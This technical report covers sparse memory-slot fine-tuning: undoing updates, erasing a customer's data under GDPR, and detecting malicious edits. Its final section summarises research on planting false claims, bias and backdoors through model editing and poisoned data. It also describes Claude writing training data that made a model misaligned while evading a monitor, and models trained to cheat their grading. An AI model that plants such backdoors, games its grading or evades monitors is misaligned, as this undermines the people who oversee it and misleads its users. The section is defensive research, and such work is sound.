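The overlap is probably worst between corrections about the same subject, which are also the ones an operator is most likely to want to separate. In the examples that Lin and colleagues examined, the selected slots clustered at the ends of names, so corrections about Germany's chancellor and Germany's president probably share the slots that the model reads at "Germany". Wu's experiments with a word-addressed table show the extreme case, in which every training example wrote to the same eight rows for formatting tokens. To undo one example's effect on those rows, an operator would have to replay all the later examples.

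### What TF-IDF selection protects

TF-IDF selection keeps updates away from the busiest slots, because a slot that appears in every background batch scores zero. This protects what those slots already held and prevents unrelated updates from sharing them.

The background counts stay fixed during fine-tuning, and they cover reads of web text, not writes by earlier updates. If the model rarely reads a slot on web text but reads it for most news about German politics, that slot will keep scoring high however many updates have changed it. TF-IDF therefore protects the model's original knowledge from updates better than it protects updates from one another. An operator could multiply the score by a factor that falls with the number of earlier updates to the slot, but this might push new facts into slots that the model does not read when those facts are reworded.

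Selecting slots by KL divergence may make updates overlap more. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it favours the slots a batch reads most, so the same slots keep receiving updates, while TF-IDF spreads its choices more widely. They say this could explain why a model trained with KL lost more of its TriviaQA score, but they did not count the repeated writes.

### Reserving slots for a single update

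A stricter rule would let only one update write to each slot. An operator could then always restore a slot's old value without erasing another update. This would limit capacity. A million slots would hold 2,000 facts at 500 slots each, or 100 passages at 10,000 slots each, far fewer than the 1,824 passages in the test. The smaller tables that Gupta and colleagues used would be full after 32 training steps.

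The rule would also make updates work less well for reworded questions, because a question benefits only from trained slots that the model also reads for it. For one fact about golf's British Open, Lin and colleagues found that the model read the same 193 slots for every wording and needed 100 trained slots to answer correctly. If an earlier update about the tournament had reserved 100 of the 193, the remaining 93 might not be enough, and the training program would then have to use slots that the model reads for only some wordings.

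The rule would need an exception for facts that change twice, so that an update can take over the slots of the one it replaces. For example, the correction for Germany's next chancellor should overwrite the slots that hold the previous correction. Withdrawing the newer update then means restoring the older update's values.

Even with this exception, reserved slots do not solve the problem of updates that read each other's slots. In the earlier example, slots A and B each had a single writer, but B still kept a trace of the withdrawn update.

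### Withdrawing an edit from a codebook

In their comparison of editors, Abdulla and colleagues mark deletion as exact for GRACE but not for WISE, which merges many edits into one matrix. Hartvigsen and colleagues write that GRACE's edits "can easily be undone", although they do not undo any in their main experiments. Both claims about GRACE hold for an edit that only added an entry, but they need qualifying when the edit also changed a neighbouring entry.

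In the codebook example, adding edit B at distance 4 from key A caused a split that cut A's radius from 3 to 2. Deleting B leaves the radius at 2, so the operator also has to restore the old value from the log.

Now suppose another edit, C, arrives after B. It also conflicts with A and lies at distance 3 from A, on the opposite side from B. The second split reduces A's radius to 1.5.

| Edits made, in order | Withdrawn | A's radius after deleting the entry only | After also restoring the logged radius | If the withdrawn edit had never happened |
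|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B, C | C | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, C | B | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Restoring the logged radius works only for the latest edit that changed it. In the last row, restoring it would stretch A's region over part of C's. The order of the edits also matters, because the published pseudocode sets the radius to half the distance to the newest conflicting key, even when that makes the radius larger. If C had come before B, A's radius would have ended at 2.

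The program can fix this by replaying the edits' effects on the radii. This takes little computation because the program only has to compare distances again. Each key comes from the frozen model and each value is trained separately, so neither has to be recomputed.

An expanded entry holds two edits under one key, which makes it harder to undo just one of them. To withdraw only the first, the operator needs the second edit's key from the log, and can then create an entry there with the expanded entry's value or train a new one. In the main question-answering test, Hartvigsen and colleagues ended up with 137 keys for 200 questions, so some keys probably served more than one question. Deleting such a key would withdraw corrections that had only their answer in common.

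### Updates in several memory layers

In a model with several memory layers, a change in a lower layer can alter which slots the higher layers read. Undoing an update can therefore disable an update made after it, even if the two share no slots.

Suppose the upper layer reads only its best-matching slot, and its slots 1 and 2 have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). For some sentence, the hidden state that reaches this layer is (1.0, 0.9), so the model reads slot 1. Update 1 changes a slot in the lower layer, which adds (0, 0.2) to the state. The state is now (1.0, 1.1), so the model reads slot 2 instead. Update 2 then corrects the model's answer to this sentence by training slot 2.

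If the operator withdraws update 1, the state returns to (1.0, 0.9) and the model reads slot 1 again. Slot 2 still holds the correction, but it no longer affects the answer, even though a comparison of the logged slots shows no conflict. Only replaying the correction would train slot 1 instead.

This matters in practice because Goyal et al. and Gupta et al. trained models with three memory layers, and Berges et al. recommend three that share one table. After every withdrawal, an operator would have to rerun the test questions for later updates to catch such cases.

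### Reversing edits without a record

Research on reversal has mostly studied edits to ordinary weights, where the old values were not kept. An early paper, *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024), instead studied false facts added to the prompt, and tried to restore the model's own answer while the false text was still there. It described reversing edits as previously unexplored. Reversing some edits while keeping others requires knowing which facts were edited, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) found that simple classifiers could detect them from the model's hidden states and output probabilities.

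To undo edits in the weights, Youssef and colleagues use the fact that ROME adds the product of two vectors to one matrix. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of such products, ranked by strength. An edit strong enough to change an answer should be among the strongest products, so the method removes the top few. In GPT2-XL, the strongest product was almost identical to the edit (cosine 0.98), and removing it restored the original next word in 87% of cases. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several products. Removing one restored the original word in only 5% of cases, and removing 15 restored it in 80%.

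The method does less well on some other editors and on large batches. AlphaEdit makes its edits less prominent, so the researchers had to remove 2,162 products from each edited matrix in Llama 3 to reach 64%. After MEMIT made 1,000 edits at once, the best recovery on three models was between 47% and 67%. Some reversals also replaced the edited answer with a new wrong one. One edit had changed the location of National Highway 45 from Georgia to Venezuela, and after the reversal GPT2-XL placed it in Mexico.

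Removing whole products undoes every edit they contain. Jiang and colleagues instead weaken individual entries of the strongest vectors. Their method trains a factor between 0 and 1 for each entry, so that the model's answers on the chosen facts resemble those of a copy with the strongest products removed. A penalty limits changes at tokens other than the end of the subject's name. The researchers made 100 edits to each model and then reversed one or 50 of them. The table shows how often the remaining edits still produced the same next word, for zsRE facts that AlphaEdit had written into GPT2-XL.

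| Method | One edit reversed | 50 edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening entries | 94.6% | 77% |
| Editing the chosen facts back with AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 53% |

Editing a single fact back works well, but 50 further edits damage many of the facts that should stay. Results for 50 edits varied a good deal between runs, especially for editing back.

Edits in several layers were harder to reverse. When Jiang and colleagues reversed 50 ROME edits in one layer of Llama 3, the model still predicted the same next word for 87% of the remaining edits and returned to the original word for 73% of the reversed facts. For MEMIT, which writes to several layers, the figures were 49% and 47%. The reversal method starts at the highest edited layer and works down, adjusting each layer after reversing those above it.

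All of these scores compare only the next predicted word with the original or edited model's prediction. An operator who has the old weights could undo the latest edit without such methods by restoring those weights, but undoing an older edit would still require reapplying the edits made after it.

### Direct tests of rollback

The clearest tests of rollback concern text memories kept outside a model. *MoM* (2026) used 140 cases in which a false update replaced a correct value. After some unrelated updates, the memory system received a message that the new value was wrong, but the message did not repeat the old one. A store that kept replaced values recovered the correct one in every case in which it had accepted the false update, while a version that deleted them recovered none. Graphiti, another memory system in the test, kept the replaced value but also recovered none, because it marked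 the value invalid and had no operation for making it valid again.

*ChronoMem* (2026) applies the snapshot procedure to an assistant's stored memories. Each write creates a new version, and a user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier one. The assistant can then use only the memories in that version. The rollback also hides every correct memory added since, because it does not replay later writes.

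No comparable test seems to exist for trained slots. Lin et al., Goyal et al. and Gupta et al. measure learning and forgetting, but do not withdraw an update. A direct test would train a model on a sequence of facts, subtract the update for one of them, and compare the result with a model trained on the same sequence without that fact. The comparison should cover the withdrawn fact, later facts about the same subject and a sample of unrelated questions. Lin et al. use one gradient step per fact and a model of 1.3 billion weights, so their set-up is small enough to repeat this test for many facts.

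## Erasing a person's data from slots

An operator who withdraws a false report needs the model to give the right answers again. When a person asks the operator to erase their data, the operator must also deal with copies and traces, and may have to show a regulator that nothing usable remains.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5 sets general duties for the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires, must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and must be able to show that it complies.

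Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure without undue delay. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the grounds, which include data the controller no longer needs, withdrawn consent, and unlawful processing. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal duties to keep the data. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into a system when they design it, taking account of cost and the state of the art.

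None of these rules apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, information is anonymous if neither the controller nor anyone else could identify the person using "all the means reasonably likely to be used". Whether the rules apply to a trained model therefore depends on whether the model is anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their data from the model directly or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators judge this case by case and may expect more resistance to attack from a public model than from one that only employees can use.

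The EDPB never treats a model as anonymous if it was designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training. A model whose slots were trained to answer questions about a named customer seems to fit that description.

A write log strengthens the case for treating slots as personal data. The EDPB observed that models usually contain only statistical relationships, not records that someone could isolate, but an operator with a log can list the slots that one update about one person changed. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October 2026, base their test on whether someone could isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer facts from it. They also apply *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, under which data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for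 another. A table of slots could then be personal data for the operator with the log, but not for a customer who has only the weights and cannot extract the facts from them.

### The Hamburg view

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had reached a different conclusion five months before the opinion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data, so nobody can demand erasure from the model itself. People can still assert their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

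The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection argues that a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that its weights record only how often such fragments go together. Unlike an ordinary identifier, such as a library card number, a fragment does not point to a particular person. The Commissioner accepts that attackers have extracted training data from some models, but does not count such attacks as a reasonable means of identifying someone, because they take too much work and may be illegal.

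The token argument is weak, because a text file also stores a name as codes that mean nothing individually. The important question is whether the stored data as a whole can reproduce the information. The EDPB holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The argument about effort is stronger, but its conclusion can change as attacks become easier. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

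Slots also undercut one of the Hamburg paper's technical premises, that a model's parameters "cannot be specifically adjusted without risking the model's overall functionality". In the single-fact test by Lin and colleagues, each update changed at most 500 of a million slots and did little damage to other answers. The paper still requires organisations that fine-tune a model on personal data to have a legal basis and to ensure that people can exercise their rights. It leaves open whether this requirement covers the fine-tuned weights or only the training files, but an operator who updates slots with personal data would be unwise to assume it covers only the files.

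### California and the pending changes in Europe

California amended its Consumer Privacy Act in September 2024 through the bill AB 1008. According to Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, the law now provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". They find this wording ambiguous when applied to language models.

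An earlier version of California's AB 1008, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)*, referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks". By July 2024 the bill referred to AI systems instead, according to a memo from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024). Under the later wording, a company that leaves a person's data in its memory slots and adds a filter to block the answer could argue that its system can no longer output the data, though the weights still hold it. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) objected even to this wording, saying it was inaccurate to treat an AI system as a format in which information is stored. California's right to deletion is also narrower than Europe's, since it covers only information that a business collected from the person who asks.

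European law may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) sets out the proposal beside the existing text. The member states announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the current definition. Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its position.

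The member states also support a provision that would make it easier to use personal data for AI. The campaign group noyb opposes it in *AI* (2026), arguing that companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, though it says the right to object would remain. The 2016 definition and the right to erasure stay in force until the EU adopts a change.

### One request from start to finish

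Suppose a company runs an assistant with one memory layer and trains its slots each week on summaries of customer complaints. One summary mentions that Anna Keller, an invented customer, has diabetes. She closes her account and asks the company to erase her data. With a full write log, the company can proceed as follows:

1. Confirm her identity and check that no exception applies.
2. Search the logged source texts for her name, account number and other identifying details, including in machine-written paraphrases.
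3. Read from the matching entries which slots those updates changed.
4. Restore a snapshot from before the first of those updates, delete her text from the training batches and replay them.
5. Look for later updates that used her data indirectly.
6. Remove her data from snapshots, saved answers, the log and any copies that others hold.
7. Test the result.
8. Document the work without writing down again what she asked to erase.

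The search can miss texts that describe her without naming her, such as "the customer who returned the insulin pump". It can also return texts about a different person named Anna Keller.

The fourth step is harder if her summary shared a batch with those of 63 other customers. The log records one set of changes for the whole batch, so subtracting them would remove all 64 summaries. Replaying the batch with only the other 63 summaries solves this, but the program scores the slots again and may choose different ones. Subtraction would also leave a trace of her summary in later updates that read the same slots.

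The EDPB's standard concerns the likelihood of obtaining someone's data, so a slot whose tenth decimal place differs because of her summary may be legally harmless. The company would have to justify that judgment with tests. After a replay, it can also argue that the table is the same as it would have been without her data, apart from rounding.

Indirect use of her data is easy to overlook. If the company used its updated model to write paraphrases for later training, the model may have mentioned her illness in a text about something else. Searching the later batches for her name would miss a sentence that says only that "a customer in Bremen" has diabetes.

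Article 19 also requires the company to tell each recipient of the table about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it published the weights, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers, but the company cannot recall downloaded copies.

### The write log is personal data too

The records that make this procedure possible contain the data that the company has to erase.

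| Record | What it can reveal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Her name and illness | Delete her passages |
| Fingerprint of the text | Whether a guessed sentence is the right one | Delete it, or add a random number beforehand |
| Old values in later entries | The slots as her update left them | Recompute them during the replay |
| Snapshots taken after her update | The whole table with her data | Rebuild or delete them |
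| Slot list filed under her name | Where the table held her data | Delete the link to her |

The old values are the easiest to miss. In the earlier single-slot example, update 1 moved the number from 0 to 5, and update 2 moved it to 6.5. If update 1 came from Keller's summary, replaying update 2 without update 1 gives 4. Deleting update 1's entry is not enough, because update 2's entry still records an old value of 5, which includes the effect of her summary. The corrected entry should show an old value of 0 and a new value of 4. Every later entry for an affected slot needs the same correction.

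Fingerprints are a smaller risk, but someone who knows the usual form of a summary could compute the fingerprint of "Anna Keller has diabetes", repeat this with other illnesses, and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint prevents this, provided that the company later deletes the number. This also works for append-only logs, such as Sigstore's public log, because the fingerprint can stay in the log without helping anyone check a guess.

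Deleting source texts early would reduce the personal data in the log, but the company could then no longer find Keller's update, and her data would remain in the slots. The GDPR does not fully resolve this conflict. Article 5 limits how long the company may keep the texts, and Article 11 does not require it to keep identifying details just to comply with the regulation.

A reasonable compromise is to encrypt each source text with its own key, store the texts apart from the slot values, and delete the key when an erasure request arrives. Deleting the key also makes the text unreadable in old backups. Storing the texts separately also helps because, according to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI*, the draft guidelines treat anonymous data as personal while it is in a database that cannot be separated from identifying data. This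 does not help the company itself much, since it holds both stores and can combine them.

The company may keep some records despite the request. The exception for legal duties covers logs that another law requires, such as the automatic logs for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, but not every record an engineer would find useful. The company also needs evidence that it handled the request, which can consist of a case number, the dates, the updates replayed and the test results. To keep next month's complaints from putting Keller's data back into the model, it may need a list of people to exclude from training. That list is personal data too, even if it stores only a coded form of her name.

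### Testing whether the fact is gone

In an extraction test, the company tries to make the model reveal the fact. It asks about Keller's health directly, in paraphrase, in other languages and with the beginning of the original summary as a prompt. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that the fact is gone. If the model reveals the illness once in 1,000 answers, 20 questions have a 2% chance of showing it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 questions. A company that holds the weights can instead measure the probability that the model assigns to the fact.

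That probability needs a comparison, because a model may guess a common illness without having seen any data about her. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a suitable measure, called exposure, in 2019. The tester lists N possible answers, ranks them by the probability that the model gives each, and computes

exposure = log₂ N − log₂(rank of the true answer)

With 1,024 illnesses on the list, exposure is 10 if the model ranks the true one first. If all illnesses were equally plausible, a model without her data would average about 1.4. Diabetes is common, so such a model might rank it fifth, which gives 7.7. If the model ranked diabetes first before the erasure and fourth afterwards, its exposure fell from 10 to 8.0, which looks high but is close to the 7.7 that a model without her data might score.

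A membership test checks whether a text was in the training data by comparing the model's error on the text with the errors of similar models that did not train on it. An unusually low error suggests that the model saw the text. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection points out that membership is not the same as storage. A positive result therefore shows that the text still influences the model, but not that anyone can extract the illness.

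The most informative test of erasure compares the resulting model with one never trained on the data. For the weights of a large model, this requires another full training run, which developers can rarely afford. Researchers therefore often use invented people. The TOFU benchmark, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in 2024, consists of questions about fictitious authors, so testers can train one model on all of them and another on all except those to be forgotten. A slot-based system needs less computation for this test, because the company can replay the updates without Keller's text and compare the result with that of a quicker method, such as subtraction. It would have to limit the test to a sample of requests, since replaying the updates for every request would make the quicker method unnecessary.

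All three tests require the company to keep the illness or the summary on file until testing ends, then delete that data along with the test transcripts. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

### How often erased information comes back

Unlearning methods for ordinary weights usually train the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answer, but researchers have often recovered such answers afterwards. Fine-tuning the model on a few related facts can bring back others that nobody retrained. Rewording the question or storing the weights at lower precision can also bring answers back. Success rates vary widely with the method and the attack, but a model that no longer gives an answer has frequently kept much of the information behind it. O'Neill and colleagues also found this for ordinary forgetting.

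Restoring or replaying slots removes the stored change, while this kind of unlearning trains a second change on top of it. An attacker who later fine-tunes the model cannot reactivate the removed values. The company loses this advantage if it trains the slots to answer "I don't know" to questions about Keller. That update suppresses the fact, as other unlearning methods do, and adds new training text containing her name. A refusal that applies only to her would also reveal to a curious user that the model once held something about her.

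To test whether a model still holds a person's erased health data, the company can fine-tune both the cleaned model and a model that never saw her data on harmless facts about her, such as the city she lives in, and then ask both about her health. If the cleaned model answers more accurately, some of the erased data is still in it.

In their three papers on sparse memory fine-tuning, Lin, Goyal and Gupta and their colleagues did not erase anyone's data, so they did not measure how completely a person's data can be removed from slots. The system in *User as Engram* would suit such an experiment because Li wrote facts about users into about 16 rows each. A researcher could restore the rows for one user and then run the tests above.

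### Data that the model learned before release

A write log covers only updates made after logging began. If the assistant's original training text included a web page about Keller's illness, no log entry links that page to any slot. Some or all of the fact may also be stored in the feed-forward layers instead of the table, particularly if the company added the memory layer to an already trained model.

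Tables with computed addresses make erasure partly possible. With Engram, a short program can list the rows for "Anna Keller", whatever training stored in them, and the operator could reset those rows. Cheng and colleagues found that switching off the whole table removed most of their model's ability to answer trivia questions, so the rows for a name may well hold much of what the model knows about that person. But they did not reset the rows for single names. Doing so would also affect every other Anna Keller and any other phrases that share those rows, and it would miss facts stored under descriptions that do not include her name.

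Correcting a fact from pretraining is easier than erasing it. If the model generates the false claim that Keller has a criminal record, a slot update can make it produce the right answer, which may satisfy her right to have inaccurate data corrected. But the old claim would remain in the pretrained weights, and a different question might still elicit it.

The remaining options for erasure are output filters, approximate unlearning and retraining. The EDPB lists output filters and techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data among measures that can reduce the risk to individuals. It notes that filters may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. If the original processing was unlawful, regulators can order a company to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, and they may weigh the technical and financial feasibility of each measure.

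That gives operators a practical reason to keep personal data out of pretraining and put it only where they can remove it. The EDPB also asks whether a model that adapts to its users changes the service for one person or for everyone. Giving each user a separate small table would confine what the model learns from Keller to her own account, and the company could erase it by deleting her table. Erasing what the model learned about her from other customers' complaints would still require the search through the log.

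## Detecting malicious or false edits

An operator who wants to undo an update or erase someone's data already knows what to remove, but may not know that a false or malicious update exists. Someone with write access can change the stored numbers directly, while someone without it can slip a false text in among those the operator uses for updates. Either method can make the model repeat a false claim or favour one group of people over another. It can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger.

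### What one edit can do

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, planted false claims in five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They tried three methods, which were ROME, fine-tuning a single layer, and stating the claim in the prompt. Some claims contradicted common sense ("Vaccines contain microchips"), and others used specialist terms ("Osteoblasts impede myelination"). After editing with ROME, Llama3-8B gave the planted answer to 90% of direct questions about the common-sense claims, up from 1%, and to 70% of rewordings, up from 10%. For the specialist claims, the figures after editing were 52% and 47%. Stating the claim in the prompt usually worked best, but it doesn't change the model that other people download.

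The same methods also introduced bias. After ROME wrote sentences such as "Poor performer in math is female" into Llama3-8B, the share of biased answers to questions about those sentences rose from 44% to 92%. Adding a single sentence about gender also made the model's answers to unrelated questions about race, religion and sexual orientation more biased.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether ordinary tests would reveal the attack. They compared harmful ROME edits with a normal correction on BoolQ (yes/no questions), NaturalQuestions, GSM8K and NLI (whether one sentence follows from another).

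| Llama3-8B | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.4 | 35.8 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| One false claim | 61.1 | 35.2 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| One biased sentence | 62.0 | 35.9 | 99.6 | 85.4 |
| One ordinary correction | 59.9 | 35.9 | 99.4 | 84.8 |

The harmful edits changed the scores no more than the correction did, which is unsurprising because these tests cover matters unrelated to the edit. The GSM8K scores are also implausibly high for a model of this size, so that test could hardly have revealed damage. A bias test did detect the biased sentences, so the attack was stealthy only to evaluators who didn't test for bias.

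*BadEdit* (2024) and *MEGen* (2024) used editing to plant backdoors. Both were motivated by earlier attacks being poorly suited to large models. According to *BadEdit*, those attacks required access to all the training data and a lot of computation. *MEGen* reports planting a backdoor with fewer than 30 samples in under 500 seconds, without affecting the model's original performance.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that people can upload and download altered models without verification. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled *EditRisk-Bench*, a set of 6,863 test items on misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour, many of which require several steps of reasoning. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ROME raised the share of planted answers from 22% to 99%, and from 22% to 58% on questions that depend on the planted fact.

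Mao and colleagues conclude that such attacks are hard to detect because they largely preserve general abilities, but their locality scores are evidence against this. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ROME scored 42%, while an editor that changed almost nothing scored 96%, so ROME probably altered more than half of the unrelated answers. An operator who still has the original model could notice this by comparing answers, which someone who downloaded only the altered copy could not do.

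### Detectors of edited facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?* describes a detector that works without the original model. For each question, it takes the model's hidden state at the last token and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. A simple classifier, trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, labels the model's answer as edited or not. The tests covered GPT-J and GPT2-XL, edited with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. The last two train a second network to produce the change in the weights.

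The table gives the range of F1 scores, which combine the share of edited facts found with the share of flagged facts that had been edited. The last column gives scores on a harder test, which used a fine-tuned version of the model and facts from a different dataset.

| Editor | Same model and dataset | Fine-tuned model, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7–98.0 | 82.7–90.8 |
| MEMIT | 74.2–88.7 | 70.4–76.8 |
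| MEND | 53.6–81.4 | Not tested |
| MALMEN | 62.0–76.0 | 6.8–63.7 |

The detector identifies ROME edits well because ROME makes the model unusually confident in the new answer. MALMEN changes the probabilities more smoothly, and a classifier trained on its zsRE edits was nearly useless on CounterFact. An update that leaves the model's confidence at a normal level would probably go undetected too. Using the detector also requires knowing the editing method, having access to the model's internal states or probabilities, and having a list of facts to check.

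That list is also a problem because the tests contained about as many edited facts as unedited ones. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 1.4% of unedited facts at best. An auditor who checked 100,000 facts, ten of them edited, would get about ten true cases and nearly 1,400 false alarms.

Youssef and colleagues recover an edit's new answer from the altered matrix alone, without a list of facts. With an edited matrix in place, they feed the model five meaningless tokens and train one of its layers until the model outputs that edit's new answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, the method recovered the new answer for 99% of unseen ROME edits in GPT2-XL and 91% in Qwen2.5. For kinds of fact absent from the training examples, the figure for Qwen2.5 was 87%. The method does not recover the question that now produces the new answer, though a separate classifier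 can suggest the type of fact. Each matrix in these tests held one edit, whereas a deployed model may hold thousands.

Someone with both the old and the new weights can compare them to try to work out which facts were edited. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) studies an attacker who does this, starting from a pool of candidate subjects and relations. An operator could use the same comparison to investigate a suspicious change. Publishing both versions of a model may also reveal private corrections.

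None of these tests covered memory slots. *Has this Fact been Edited?* excluded codebook editors such as GRACE on the grounds that a user can undo their edits by removing the added module. Removing it works if the user knows the module is there and does not need its legitimate edits.

### Comparing the table with the log

An operator can detect unrecorded edits to a slot table regardless of how they affect the model's behaviour. The operator applies every logged write to a trusted copy of the original table, then compares the result with the table in use. Any slot that differs has changed without a record. The comparison takes seconds, even for a million slots.

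Comparing memory slots before and after an update gives a clear result only if the update used plain SGD. Standard AdamW also changes slots that the update did not select, and a malicious change could go unnoticed among those differences.

Integrity checks need to cover the keys as well as the values, because an attacker who changes a half-key changes which texts activate the slots that share it, while every value still matches the log. Enlarging a deferral radius in a codebook or changing the routing threshold in WISE has an equivalent effect. The background counts also need protection, because they determine which slots later updates will change.

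| What changed | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| A slot value, outside the update program | The table differs from the log |
| A half-key, the query network or a base weight | The fingerprint of the fixed weights differs |
| Both the table and the log | A signed fingerprint kept on another system differs |
| A slot value, through an approved update on a false text | None of these checks |

The case in the second row is simple only if the rest of the model stays frozen. The fingerprint of those weights should then never change, so altering even one weight triggers an alarm. If the operator also fine-tunes the base model, most of its weights change legitimately, and a malicious change is much harder to detect.

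Hartvigsen and colleagues make a related argument for GRACE. They write that a bad actor could use any editor to make a model more hateful. Edits written directly into weights are hard to trace, they argue, but anyone can inspect GRACE's codebook to see what each value makes the model predict.

Edits stored as separate entries are easier to find than to interpret. An operator can check the entries against the log and disable only those without a matching record. But the stored key does not show which questions will trigger the entry, and the answer saved beside it is only a label, so an attacker could pair a harmless label with a harmful value. An edit that only expands an existing entry is also harder to notice because it adds no new key. Hartvigsen and colleagues did not test whether an inspector could find harmful edits in a codebook.

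### False texts in approved updates

An update trained on a false text passes every check in the table above, because the right program wrote it, its source is logged, and somebody approved it. Two studies from late 2026 found gaps in the obvious defence, which is to screen texts before training.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers asked a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, because a real attacker would seldom have the monitor to practise on,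 and the monitor is only one of several defences.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmful data can look harmless even when someone tests it by training a model on it. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list began with the name Michael, and no list contained any German. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists to the training data, requested with other names or no name, the model answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German and none of the others.

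The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of an assistant cheating on its grading, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were harmless, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%.

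Their explanation is that the poisoned examples do not show whether the trait belongs to the task or to the trigger, since the two always occur together. Training then tends to link it to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule this out and leave the trigger. They express this in a simple formula for the share L of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

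Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 matching clean lists. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03. This matches the experiment with German answers, in which replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German.

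The effect has limits. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists, however much clean data there was. Gemma-3-4b-it never gave the German answers when trained with plain SGD instead of AdamW. In the cheating experiment, most answers stayed harmless even with the mixture.

Neither study used memory slots, so it is unknown whether their results apply here. Plain SGD, which Lin and colleagues found best for sparse memory fine-tuning, may offer some protection. But the method for choosing slots may make a hidden trigger harder to detect. A trigger is likely to be a rare word or phrase, and TF-IDF favours slots that the model seldom reads for other text. An update that contains a trigger might therefore store it in slots that the model never reads during ordinary tests.

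The experiments by Clarke and colleagues also complicate tracing. Removing either the clean lists or the poisoned ones and retraining would eliminate the German answers, so an operator who withdrew groups of updates to find the responsible ones could blame an innocent source.

### From prevention to quarantine

No published procedure for auditing a slot table seems to exist, but an operator can combine the available checks:

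1. **Restrict writes.** Let only one program change the table, and let only a few people approve updates. Whoever supplies the texts should not also approve them.
2. **Sign each version.** After every update, sign a fingerprint of the table and of the frozen weights, and keep the signing key and the signatures away from the machines that run the model.
3. **Compare regularly.** Check the table against the log, including the copy that the running system has loaded, since an attacker could alter that copy and leave the file alone.
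4. **Examine unexplained changes.** List the texts that read the changed slots and project the changes onto the vocabulary.
5. **Test with and without possible triggers.** Compare the answers with those of the model before the update.
6. **Quarantine.** Go back to the last verified version while investigating, and keep the suspect copy as evidence.

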